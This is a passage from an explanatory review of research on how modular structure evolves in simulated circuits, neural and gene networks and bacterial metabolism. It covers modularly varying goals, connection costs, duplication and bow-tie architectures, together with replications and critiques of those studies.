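$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 4(1-s) - 2\varepsilon s, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = -2\varepsilon d,$$

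and under the second goal according to

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -2\varepsilon s, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = 4(1-d) - 2\varepsilon d.$$

Each goal quickly corrects one quantity and barely affects the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one unit of time under the second goal removes about 98 per cent of the error in $d$, and one unit under the first goal then shrinks $d$ by only 2 per cent. As the goals alternate, $s$ and $d$ both stay close to 1, so $a_{11}$ stays close to 1 and $a_{12}$ stays close to 0.

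Kashtan and colleagues describe this as a memory of previous goals. The memory fades if one goal lasts too long. Under the first goal alone, $d$ decays towards zero over a time of order $1/\varepsilon$, and the first row returns to two halves. In the model, modules therefore last only while the goals keep changing.

In the same equations, alternating the goals rapidly speeds up convergence. Under a fixed goal, the slowest part of the approach to the best matrix has a rate of $2\varepsilon$, so convergence takes time of order $1/\varepsilon$. If the two goals alternate rapidly, every part of the approach has a rate of about 2, so the convergence time no longer depends on $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, convergence is about 100 times faster when the goals alternate.

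This is a limited explanation of the circuit results. In the model, a system with a fixed goal meets that goal almost at once, because $s$ approaches 1 at a rate of about 4. It then drifts slowly towards the matrix with the lowest penalty among the many that meet the goal. The circuit experiments instead measured how long populations took to find any perfect solution. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model has none of the plateaus and local peaks that slow evolution in more complex systems.

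### What the proof assumes

Kashtan and colleagues also prove a version for matrices of any size. If a fixed goal consists of $k$ independent input-output pairs, with $k$ less than $N$, the system moves at a rate of only $2\varepsilon$ in $N - k$ directions. If the goals together contain $N$ independent pairs and one modular matrix satisfies them all, rapidly alternating between the goals leads quickly to that matrix. The modular matrix generally has a higher penalty than the best solution for a single goal. In an example with three inputs and three outputs, its penalty is $5\varepsilon$, while the best non-modular matrix has a penalty of $3.7\varepsilon$.

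Changing goals lead to a modular matrix only if such a matrix satisfies all the goals. If the goals share a non-modular solution instead, the system converges on that solution just as quickly. Changing goals narrow the possible solutions, and the content of the goals determines whether the remaining solution is modular.

In the linear model, the goals need not change over time. A single fixed goal that contained both pairs, (1, 1) to (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, −1), would also select the identity. Alternation matters more for a logic circuit with one output, because the circuit cannot give both the AND and the OR of the same inputs at the same time.

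Some part of the circuits also has to change at every switch, whereas in the basic model one matrix can satisfy both goals. Kashtan and colleagues therefore studied goals with slightly different modular solutions. The matrix still became modular, then moved back and forth between the two solutions. This worked as long as each goal lasted long enough for the matrix to adapt, but not long enough for it to start drifting towards the non-modular optimum.

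The form of the cost also matters. Squaring gives two connections of strength ½ a lower total cost than one connection of strength 1. If the cost were proportional to the absolute strengths, $H$ and $I$ would both have a cost of $2\varepsilon$. If it were proportional to the number of connections, the identity would have the lower cost, with two connections instead of four. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions for a cost based on absolute strengths, but in the two-by-two example a fixed goal favours the tangled $H$ only because the strengths are squared. Clune and colleagues found that selection for low connection costs can itself make networks modular.

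Another assumption is about mutation. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals lead to modular structure when mutations multiply a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they add a random number to it. Multiplication leaves zero-strength connections at zero and usually keeps very weak ones weak, so populations accumulate near matrices with many missing connections. Addition moves weak connections away from zero as easily as it moves strong ones. The abstract describes multiplication as the better model of biological mutations. The 2009 model uses smooth hill climbing, which does not capture this difference.

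### New goals made of old subgoals

A system that has switched between the same goals thousands of times could be good only at that switch. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, therefore tested evolved populations on new goals. The populations consisted of logic circuits or simulated RNA molecules, and the goal for the RNA was to fold into a given shape.

In the main circuit experiment, the subproblems changed. The starting goal was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), and a switch could replace either XOR with EQ, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal. Within a few thousand generations, populations evolved the ability to adapt to a switch, often in a single generation and usually with one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved on a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to adapt to a switch.

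Parter and colleagues traced this ability to a few positions in the genome that they call "genetic triggers". They looked for positions whose content changed when the goal did. In one evolved circuit they found two, each of which helped the circuit adapt to a different goal. The populations also had less genetic variety than those with a fixed goal, so their fast adaptation did not come from keeping a wide range of circuits.

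To test how well the genomes handled new goals, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers from the two kinds of population and let them compete. When the new goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, descendants of the genomes that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 75 per cent of runs with circuits and 68 per cent with RNA. If both kinds of genome had been equally well prepared, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

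Circuits evolved under changing goals also won about 70 per cent of the time when one subgoal was new, such as when AND or NOR replaced an XOR. RNA molecules showed no significant advantage on new subgoals. On randomly chosen functions, circuits from the two backgrounds were equally likely to win. The benefit was therefore limited to goals that grouped the inputs in the familiar way, with one function of x and y, another of w and z, and a third that combined the results.

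Parter and colleagues also found evidence of functional modularity when they measured how much a mutation in one part of a circuit disturbed the others. The median disturbance was 0.01 in circuits evolved under changing goals and 0.04 in circuits evolved under a fixed goal, on a measure that ranged from 0 to 0.1 across a random sample of working circuits.

The RNA results are less informative than the circuit results about where modules come from. Any molecule that folds into the target shape has separate loops, so it is modular by definition, however it evolved. A circuit can compute a modular function with either a modular or a non-modular design, so circuits can test whether changing goals produce modules.

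Circuits that adapted well usually had more gates than the best circuits for a single goal. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and added a slight penalty for extra gates, the circuits lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations.

### A failed replication

Kashtan and Alon took part in all of this supporting work, so independent tests are valuable. In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment with the eight-pixel images and mostly failed. The team's networks were just as tangled when the goal alternated between "both" and "either" as when it was fixed. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selection made no difference.

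The replication was not exact. Kashtan and Alon used a specific method for choosing which networks became parents. The team used simpler methods, arguing that an effect general enough to explain modularity in biology should not depend on such a detail. The team also skipped the logic circuits because the neural networks were easier to implement. The result is therefore evidence that the effect is fragile, but it doesn't establish whether the original experiment works when repeated exactly. Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it.

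The team suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals can favor a tangled network that happens to be tuned to that particular switch. In the image task, though, a modular network can make the switch by changing one number. Suppose its final neuron adds the outputs of the two detectors, each 0 or 1, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 computes "both" and a threshold of 0.5 computes "either". A tangled network cannot switch with fewer changes. The team's explanation is more plausible if many tangled networks can also switch with one change, because evolution would then be more likely to find one of them than a modular network.

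Parter and colleagues had already seen something similar with pairs of non-modular goals whose solutions lay only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between these goals evolved to switch rapidly without becoming modular, but they were generally very poor at adapting to new goals. The circuits they evolved under modularly varying goals did better on new combinations, which tuning to familiar switches alone would not explain.

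The AI Safety Camp team also considered a simpler explanation, that its search could not find modular networks. To test the tuning explanation, the team proposed drawing goals at random, without repeats, from a large set with the same subproblems. A non-modular network tuned to one particular switch between goals would then have no advantage. Evolution might produce modules, or it might fail to find any good solution.

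The image task is too small for such a test because there are only 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no answers into one, and six of them ignore at least one of the answers. The team instead suggested giving a network two handwritten digits, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and training it to output $aM_1 + bM_2$, with $a$ and $b$ changing during training. The network would not receive $a$ and $b$ as inputs, so it would have to adjust to each change.

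A reader of this proposal ran a small version of it with gradient descent, changing $a$ and $b$ every ten passes through the data. As a rough measure of modularity, the reader replaced one digit and recorded how much the network's internal activity changed. The average relative change was 0.68 for networks trained on the plain sum and 0.55 for those trained with changing multipliers. The smaller change may mean that the networks processed the two digits more separately. But this is weak evidence that varied goals help, because the experiment used only about four random starting points for each method, some runs with changing goals failed to learn the task, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

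### Gene networks that switch without modules

In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, Shin and MacCarthy (2015) give a clear example of fast switching without modularity. They simulated a population of hosts and one of parasites. Each individual had a network of ten genes that regulated one another, and its phenotype was the pattern of gene activity the network settled into. Parasites did well if their pattern resembled a randomly chosen host's, and hosts did well if their pattern differed from a parasite's. Cuckoo finches are in a similar contest with the birds that raise their chicks, and evolve eggs that look like the host's.

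Under strong selection, both populations came to alternate between one pattern and its exact opposite. The chance that a mutation would flip the whole pattern rose from almost zero to about 8 per cent. The connections where such a mutation could act were scattered across the network, and after a flip used up one sensitive connection, another tended to appear elsewhere. Shin and MacCarthy found that modularity did not increase under any combination of settings they tried.

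This is not a fair test of modularly varying goals, because the entire pattern flips and no subproblem stays the same for a module to preserve. But it supports the AI Safety Camp team's explanation, since it shows that evolution can produce networks that handle a repeated switch very well without modules.

Shin and MacCarthy also tested this more directly. They evolved a single population of gene networks, switching every 50 generations between Kashtan and Alon's two goals, (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z) and (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). Each network had four input genes and six regulatory genes, one of which gave the output. Some connections remained sensitive for long periods, much like the genetic triggers in the circuits, but modularity again did not increase.

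This result is hard to interpret because the networks' average fitness never rose above 0.75 for either goal. A network that always outputs 0 scores 0.75 under the AND goal, since it is right for 12 of the 16 inputs, and one that always outputs 1 gets the same score under the OR goal. Most of the networks may therefore never have solved the XOR subproblems, and a network cannot have a module for a subproblem it has not solved. The experiment shows that alternating goals do not guarantee modules, but it provides little evidence about what would happen in gene networks that could perform the task.

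Gene networks can evolve modules under other conditions. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, selected networks to produce new patterns of gene activity, such as an organism might need in a particular part of its body. Selection favoured networks that could produce several partly overlapping patterns at the same time. Modularity increased without any alternation between goals, and the modules consisted of genes whose activity changed together. To find out why their own networks behaved differently, Shin and MacCarthy tested models that mixed features of the two studies, but none became more modular. They concluded that modularity evolves only under very specific conditions.

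## Can modules evolve when the goal stays the same?

Modules can evolve under a fixed goal if connections use resources. A nerve fibre takes material to build, energy to run and time to carry a signal. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, suggested in 1899 that economising on these resources might make nervous systems modular. On this hypothesis, modules are a by-product of economical wiring, so they can evolve without helping an organism adapt to later goals. Clune and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the eight-pixel image task, with the goal fixed at "both".

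### Selecting for short connections

Each population had 1,000 networks, which were random at the start. A network had eight inputs, up to 14 neurons in three hidden layers, and one output neuron. Every weight was −2, −1, 1 or 2. Mutations added or removed a connection, or moved a weight or threshold by one step. Fifty trials selected for performance alone, and another fifty for both performance and short connections.

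An algorithm placed each network's hidden neurons to minimize the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, and that minimum sum was the network's cost. The strength of a connection did not affect the cost. Cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so that performance would matter more.

After 25,000 generations, the best networks from the trials differed as follows:

| | Performance alone | Performance and short connections |
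|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right pixels in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with neurons that answered both subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |

To explain why the extra demand improved performance, Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with lower connection costs were easier to optimise because they had fewer parameters. In a separate search, they looked for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including non-modular ones, so selection for performance alone would do little to favour modules. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

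When Clune and colleagues shuffled the pixels' positions, the median Q was still 0.35. The modules therefore did not depend on the left pixels sitting next to one another, a layout in which a penalty on connection length might favour a left-right split. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modules, or even reduce the number of connections. In these simulations, modules depended on selection against connections, not just a mutational tendency to lose them.

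Part of the rise in Q may come from having fewer connections. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random networks of ten genes without selection. Those with 20 connections had an average Q of 0.28, and those with 50 averaged 0.14. Connection costs also raised Q on the non-modular task of detecting any four black pixels. The neurons that answered the left and right subproblems are therefore better evidence of useful modules than Q is.

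It is unclear how much of the modularity in organisms this mechanism explains. Nervous systems seem to economise on wiring, but Clune and colleagues say that connection costs in gene and other cellular networks need more study. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes their model as highly abstract, with low structural accuracy, because it doesn't represent a real animal.

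### Modules first, reuse afterwards

The fixed-goal trials did not reward reuse over time, because the left detector only had to serve one goal. To test whether the evolved networks could adapt to another goal, Clune and colleagues collected 50 perfect networks that had evolved with a connection cost and 50 that had evolved without one, then switched the goal. They repeated the experiment 50 times for each network, keeping the connection cost for the networks that had evolved with it.

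Networks that had evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to go from "both" to "either", compared with 65 for networks that had evolved without it. In the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

A network with two detectors can switch to the new goal by adjusting only its final neuron, reusing both detectors unchanged.

Modularly varying goals favour modules through repeated changes of goal, whereas connection costs produce modules first, and these can be useful when the goal later changes. Clune and colleagues suggest that the two processes could work in sequence, because selection for adaptability cannot favour modules until a population has some modularity. When they combined connection costs with changing goals, Q was higher than with either alone.

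Modularity may not explain the fast adaptation, since networks evolved under a connection cost also have fewer connections to adjust. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) partly separated these explanations. Its main task used nested logic functions: an AND for each of four pairs of inputs, an XOR for each pair of those answers, and a final AND. As before, a connection cost produced more modular networks that solved more of the subproblems. Mengistu and colleagues then selected for accurate networks with few connections but a low modularity score.

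These networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, yet they contained neurons that solved more of the subproblems, and they adapted faster to a new task. Mengistu and colleagues attribute this to hierarchy, meaning that the networks built larger solutions from smaller ones. Sparse connections may also have helped. Either way, the result counts against the view that a network needs high structural modularity to adapt quickly to related goals.

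### What different costs favour

The form of the cost determines whether selection favours sparse networks at all. The two-by-two matrix model of Kashtan and colleagues shows why. Its first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), so the entries in each row must add up to 1. Besides the identity matrix $I$ and the matrix of halves $H$, the goal also allows

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

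The matrix $P$ swaps the two inputs, while $C$ copies the first input to both outputs. With only the first goal in force, and leaving out the common factor ε, the costs are:

| Matrix | Sum of squared strengths | Sum of absolute strengths | Number of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$, all halves | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $I$, identity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $P$, swap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $C$, copy the first input | 2 | 2 | 2 |

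Penalising squared connection strengths favours $H$, the most spread-out matrix. With a penalty on absolute strengths, all the matrices that meet the goal and have no negative entries tie for the lowest penalty. Penalising the number of connections favours sparse matrices, but $I$ is only one of four that meet the goal with two connections. Another copies the second input to both outputs.

If the goal changed to mapping (1, −1) to itself, only $I$ would still work, because $P$ would give (−1, 1) and $C$ would give (1, 1). Yet $P$ is as modular as $I$, since each output depends on a single input in both. A cost can therefore produce a sparse, modular design whose modules are useless for the next goal.

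The solutions tie under absolute strengths because the two inputs are equal. Suppose the first goal were to turn (2, 1) into (2, 1). The identity's absolute strengths would sum to 2, but taking both outputs from the first input, with strengths of 1 and ½, would reduce the sum to 1.5. Minimizing this sum favors the larger input because it needs weaker connections, regardless of what later goals will require. Minimizing squared strengths would still spread the connections over both inputs.

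In the image task, by contrast, the current goal contains the useful subproblems. Whether there is an object on the left depends only on the four left pixels, so a network can save connections by processing those pixels separately. Connection costs can help evolution find subproblems already in the goal, but they give no information about subproblems that only future goals will share. Clune and colleagues' cost depended on the length of connections, and squaring the lengths did not have the spreading effect of squaring connection strengths.

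Sparse networks can also evolve without a penalty on connections. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* gives the example of a system with two adjustable numbers that must add up to 1. Populations gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1) when mutations multiplied the numbers by random factors, but remained spread out when mutations added random amounts. The goal doesn't favour either sparse solution over the other. Modular structures evolved when the fixed goal specified which groups of inputs should affect which groups of outputs, so the division into modules came from the goal.

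*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) compared different costs on connections in simulated gene networks. The networks evolved on three target patterns that alternated over time, from a family of eight built from the same parts. The study then tested whether the networks readily produced other patterns in the family. When the parts varied independently, networks produced new combinations more readily under a cost that favoured few connections than under one that favoured weak connections. Because the goals changed in these simulations, the result does not show that a cost alone would lead networks to evolve the right parts.

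Too large a penalty on connections can remove the benefit. *How to fit in* reports that, in simulations of cell differentiation, penalizing connections improved performance in new environments only up to a point. Beyond that point, the networks probably had too few connections to compute what they needed to.

### Learning a new skill without losing an old one

In the networks described so far, weights changed only by mutation between generations. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) asked whether connection costs would also help networks that learn during their lifetimes. Such networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task changes the connections that an old task depends on.

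The simulated animals encountered four foods every summer and four different ones every winter. In each season, two foods were nutritious and two were poisonous. These were assigned at random for each lifetime, so animals could not inherit the knowledge of which foods to eat. A season lasted five days, with each of its foods appearing once a day, and a lifetime covered three summers and three winters. An animal that remembered through the winter which summer foods were nutritious did not have to learn this again.

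Each network had separate inputs for the summer and winter foods, and two more for reward and punishment. Some of its neurons could speed up or slow down learning at particular connections. The wiring evolved over 20,000 generations. In 100 trials, selection favored performance alone, and in another 100 it also favored having fewer connections.

The median performance was 0.94 with the cost and 0.78 without it, on a scale where eating everything, or nothing, scores 0.5. The reward and punishment inputs were in a different module from the food inputs in 31 per cent of the trials with the cost and 4 per cent of those without it. Ellefsen and colleagues call this a separate learning module. The networks that evolved with the cost but had no such module were still more modular than those that evolved without the cost (median Q of 0.25 compared with 0.20).

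To check whether better memory explained the advantage, they ran the evolution again but randomised the learned connections at the end of every season. Networks with and without the cost then both scored 0.91, so the cost seems to have helped mainly by letting networks keep old associations while learning new ones. Networks without the cost did better when they had to forget than when they didn't, probably because what they learned in one season interfered with learning in the next.

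Whether modularity caused the improvement is less clear. Networks that evolved with the connection cost had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 for those that evolved without it, and Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity itself may reduce forgetting. Networks with a separate learning module had a median score of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for networks without one. But about nine in ten of the networks with a separate learning module had evolved with the connection cost, so this comparison does not isolate the module's effect.

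If modules did help, they did so in two ways. A learning module that handles reward and punishment can be reused in both seasons. The summer and winter associations benefit from separate connections, because sharing connections causes forgetting. The same network may therefore need to reuse one part and keep others separate.

### Producing several patterns at once

A fixed goal can also favour modules if it requires the same system to do several things. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated networks of ten genes that switched one another on and off. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of activity. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both this pattern and a second one from different starting conditions, as cells in different parts of a body must. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and five had opposite states.

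Some genes must stay the same in both patterns and others must change. Connections between the two groups tend to interfere with this when genes in one group depend heavily on genes in the other, so selection favours networks with few such connections. Modularity increased in most of the 200 populations, and the genes in each group tended to end up in the same module. When all ten genes differed between the two patterns, populations still evolved to produce both, but modularity did not increase because there was no group of unchanging genes to separate from the rest.

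Espinosa-Soto and Wagner also tested whether old modules could help produce new patterns. After populations had evolved three patterns, selection favoured a fourth that combined one module's activity from the second pattern with the other module's activity from the third. Fitness rose much faster than when the fourth pattern was random. This is evidence that the networks could reuse familiar groups of genes, but it doesn't establish that they needed modules to do so, because the experiment didn't compare modular and non-modular networks on the same target.

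In his later study, Espinosa-Soto used similar simulations to separate the effects of multiple patterns from those of sparsity. He changed how likely mutations were to add connections, without penalizing networks for having more of them. Sparse networks tend to have a high Q, so he measured how many standard deviations a network's modularity was above the average for random networks with the same number of connections.

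When selection favoured two patterns, this score rose from −0.14 to 2.57 in networks with about 30 of 100 possible connections, and still rose from 0.07 to 1.29 in networks with about 70. With only one pattern, making the networks sparser did not raise modularity above the level expected by chance. Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary for modules to evolve in gene networks, but that it strengthens the effect of other pressures.

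His results are compatible with those of Clune and colleagues. A single pattern of gene activity contains no obvious subproblems, while their image task contains two. He also made networks sparse by changing mutation, not by penalizing connections.

### Duplicating modules

Evolution can also produce new modules by copying old ones. In *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to pick up objects and drop them outside an arena. Each controller had four outputs, one each for the left wheel, the right wheel, picking up and releasing. In one design, each output had two competing modules from the start, while in another it began with one module that a mutation could duplicate. Each module included a selector neuron, and the module with the more active selector controlled the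 output.

Calabretta and colleagues ran each design ten times for 1,000 generations and checked whether the modules specialised in different stages of the task, such as finding an object or carrying it to a wall. Modules were significantly associated with stages in all ten runs with duplication, but in only five of the ten runs that started with two modules.

Tracing the ancestors of one successful robot showed how specialisation began. The module for the left wheel was duplicated in generation 329. In the next generation, two mutations to the selectors made the copies take turns, depending mostly on whether the robot was carrying an object. The robot's behaviour did not change, because both copies produced the same output. One generation later, a mutation altered one copy's output and improved performance. Modules that start out different are less likely to pass through such a harmless intermediate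 stage.

Before the duplication, one module drove the left wheel both when the robot was searching and when it was carrying something. Afterwards, evolution had replaced this reuse with a separate, specialised copy for each situation. The two modular designs performed about equally well, so specialisation brought no measurable advantage, although Calabretta and colleagues note that both may already have been close to the best possible performance. Both did better than a design with only one module per output, but that design also had fewer adjustable weights.

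Duplication may produce modular designs that evolution cannot reach through small changes to a network's wiring. Tosh's *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* started from an earlier finding that large networks with a fixed modular design did better than non-modular networks of the same size. The networks had 96 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and one output, and had to respond to 100 randomly chosen input patterns out of 256. Tosh let their connections evolve, selecting only for accuracy, without penalizing connections or changing the goal during a run.

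The networks did not become modular in any of the variations Tosh tried, which included different sizes, tasks, mutation rates and starting connections. The large networks often ended up less accurate than the fixed modular design. Tosh concludes that they became stuck at local optima, where small changes no longer helped even though a better modular design existed. Better performance is therefore not enough for modules to evolve if selection cannot reach them through gradual improvements.

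He then tried duplicating a small network with eight inputs and four hidden neurons. After it had evolved for 1,000 generations, a mutation copied all of it, including its weights, and connected the copy to new inputs. Three more rounds of doubling gave 16 modules. Accuracy fell after each doubling but then recovered, generally to above its previous level, and larger networks took longer to recover. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra inputs and neurons, because Tosh did not compare these networks with non-modular ones that grew by the same amount. The modules were also copies working on separate inputs, so their success is not evidence of reuse.

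## Are the parts of living things modular, and are they reused?

Simulated evolution can show that changing goals or a penalty on connections can produce modules, but not that either did so in real organisms. Biologists can use bacteria to test the first explanation, because they have mapped the metabolism of many species and know roughly where each one lives. If changing goals favour modules, species from changeable habitats should have more modular metabolisms than species from stable ones.

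### Bacteria in stable and changeable habitats

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, tested this prediction on 117 species. Each node in their networks is a chemical, and two chemicals are linked if a reaction converts one into the other. They left out water, ATP and other chemicals that take part in so many reactions that they would connect almost everything. They ranked habitats in six classes by how much they change, from the nearly constant surroundings of bacteria that can live only with a host to the soil.

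Species from more variable habitats had more modular metabolic networks, with a correlation of 0.63 between habitat class and normalised Q. Network size may explain some of this correlation, because these species also have larger networks. Shrinking every network to 60 chemicals left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.59, but controlling statistically for size reduced it to 0.24. Three of the six habitat classes contained only 12 species in total, so the trend depends mainly on the other three.

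Parter and colleagues attribute the trend to subgoals that are present only some of the time. For example, a bacterium must make the amino acid histidine unless its surroundings contain it, in which case the bacterium can import histidine and shut down the pathway that makes it. Separate pathways are useful if the bacterium needs different combinations of them at different times.

*E. coli* moves between its host's body and the outside world, while its relative *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. Both need a compound called AICAR. *E. coli* can make it by two separate routes, one in the histidine pathway and one in the pathway for purines, which are building blocks of DNA. *Buchnera* has to make histidine all the time, so it can rely on the histidine pathway for its AICAR too. It has partly merged the two pathways, and many of the genes now serve both functions.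 In this case, the less modular network reuses more. This works because *Buchnera* always needs histidine and AICAR at the same time. If it sometimes stopped making histidine, it would also lose its supply of AICAR.

Later studies weakened the evidence for the general trend. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* (Zhou and Nakhleh, 2012) analysed networks of enzymes, instead of chemicals, in 1,021 species. It found a similar habitat trend, but the number of enzymes followed the same trend, and its correlation with normalised modularity was 0.85. For example, bacteria that live inside insects have lost many genes they no longer need, and their smaller networks have lower modularity scores. Habitat made a significant difference to modularity in only 4 of 16 groups of species with similar numbers of enzymes. Chance alone would produce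 about one such result in 16, so habitat may still have a small effect.

Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the original analysis on 115 of the species with a newer database of reactions and found a correlation of −0.03 between habitat variability and modularity. The same method gave 0.31 with an older version of the database, so the new data seem to have removed the trend. The update had enlarged the typical network by about half. In species from variable habitats, more of the new links joined chemicals already in the network, which Takemoto suspects blurred the boundaries between modules. In species that depend on a host, the update more often added whole new pathways.

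The result also depends on which kind of network is measured. Takemoto found that networks of chemicals are slightly less modular in bacteria that need oxygen than in bacteria that live without it. Zhou and Nakhleh found the opposite for networks of enzymes.

Even a firm correlation would not show that modules evolved because they help a species adapt. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) sampled random networks with as many reactions as *E. coli*, keeping only those that could produce everything a cell needs in a chosen set of up to 89 environments, which differed only in their carbon source. A module was a set of reactions whose rates always change in fixed proportion. Networks that worked in more environments had more modules, although the procedure did not select for adaptability. Being able to live in many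 environments may therefore be enough to make a metabolism more modular. Other causes may also contribute, because the real *E. coli* network was more modular than even the most versatile random ones.

Habitat classes also rank environments only by how much they vary, not by whether they vary modularly. A bacterium faces modularly varying goals if histidine and purines come and go independently in its surroundings. If its surroundings just get hotter, it may need to alter most of its enzymes at once. How often natural environments change modularly is still unknown, and finding out would require records of which nutrients vary independently.

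### Many inputs, few intermediates

Metabolism also has a bow-tie structure, in which reuse is easier to see than modularity. A bow-tie network turns many inputs into a few shared intermediates, called the waist, and turns those into many outputs. *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2015) describes how cells break down a wide range of nutrients into 12 precursor molecules, from which they build their proteins, carbohydrates and nucleic acids. Similarly, a power grid turns energy from coal, oil and sunlight into the same standard current for every appliance.

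The waist of a bow-tie is a narrow interface that many outputs reuse. But a molecule that takes part in nearly everything does not belong to one cluster more than another, and a bow-tie need not contain any part dedicated to a single output. Like other shared parts, the waist is hard to change.

Friedlander and colleagues simulated the evolution of networks with several layers, in which a matrix of connection strengths carries signals from each layer to the next. The goal is a matrix that gives the desired outputs for any inputs, such as

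$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 6 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the three outputs depend on the inputs $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ only through one number, $s_1 + 2s_2 + 3s_3$. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is 1, and a waist of one node is enough. But most networks that meet such a goal have no waist. Bow-ties evolved reliably only when the goal had a low rank and mutations multiplied connection strengths instead of adding to them. The same mutation rule favoured modules in other simulations.

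Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, found that whether a bow-tie evolves also depends on the starting strengths of the connections. When the connections started out very weak, a narrow waist appeared early in evolution whatever the rank of the goal. The waist then stayed narrow if the rank was low, but widened again if the goal had full rank. When the connections started out strong, bow-ties usually did not appear, even with a goal of rank 1.

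A network with two middle nodes shows why. Let $I_k$ be the total strength of the connections into middle node $k$, and $R_k$ the total strength of those leaving it. If every entry of the goal is $g$ and the connections are still far too weak to meet it, then

$$\frac{dI_k}{dt} = \frac{dR_k}{dt} = 2\eta g\, I_k R_k,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of change. Strong connections grow much faster than weak ones. Suppose both totals start at 0.02 for one node and 0.01 for the other. By the time the stronger node's connections have grown a hundredfold, those of the weaker node have only about doubled. The network then comes close to its goal through the stronger node alone, and there is little pressure left to strengthen the other.

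Itoh and colleagues conclude that bow-ties may be a side effect of evolution rather than an adaptation. As further support, their simulations show that a waist can persist even when it limits performance. Once a waist of one node had formed, it stayed narrow for 10,000 generations while the goal kept switching between full-rank matrices, which no network with such a waist can match exactly. The side-effect explanation depends on connections having been weak at first, which they think may have been true early in evolution, when molecules hardly interacted. It applies to networks that carry signals. They excluded metabolism, where the conservation of matter makes the problem much harder, so the 12 precursors may need a different explanation.

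### Gene groups that are not modules

Researchers often look for modules in biological data using methods that can detect only modules. Melo, Pallares and Ayroles (2024), in *Reassessing the modularity of gene co-expression networks using the Stochastic Block Model*, compared one such method with a more general one. They used data on the activity of more than 5,000 genes in fruit flies, from over 200 head samples and over 200 body samples, and linked genes whose activity was correlated across flies.

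The standard method, WGCNA, looks for groups of genes that correlate more strongly with one another than with other genes. The stochastic block model groups genes that have similar patterns of correlation across the network, so genes that correlate with the same outside genes can form a group even if they do not correlate with one another. It chooses the grouping that gives the shortest description of the whole network, so it adds a group only when the data justify it.

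WGCNA placed only 30 to 40 per cent of the genes in modules, with seven modules for each tissue. The block model placed every gene in a group, with 82 groups for the head and 78 for the body at its finest level. About two thirds of these groups contained more genes with a shared known function than expected by chance, and this was true of both modular and non-modular groups. Genes for the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, formed several small groups that were hardly modular. WGCNA put them in modules of about 300 genes, along with genes for unrelated processes such as cell respiration.

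Across all levels of the block model's grouping, the highest Q was 0.14 in the head and 0.035 in the body. These scores are low, but the block model does not maximise Q, so another division of the same genes might score higher. The result shows that groups of genes with a common function need not be structural modules. It is not evidence of reuse, because the block model puts each gene in only one group at each level and so cannot show that a gene serves two functions. Correlated activity also does not show that the genes affect one another.

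### Brain regions with many uses

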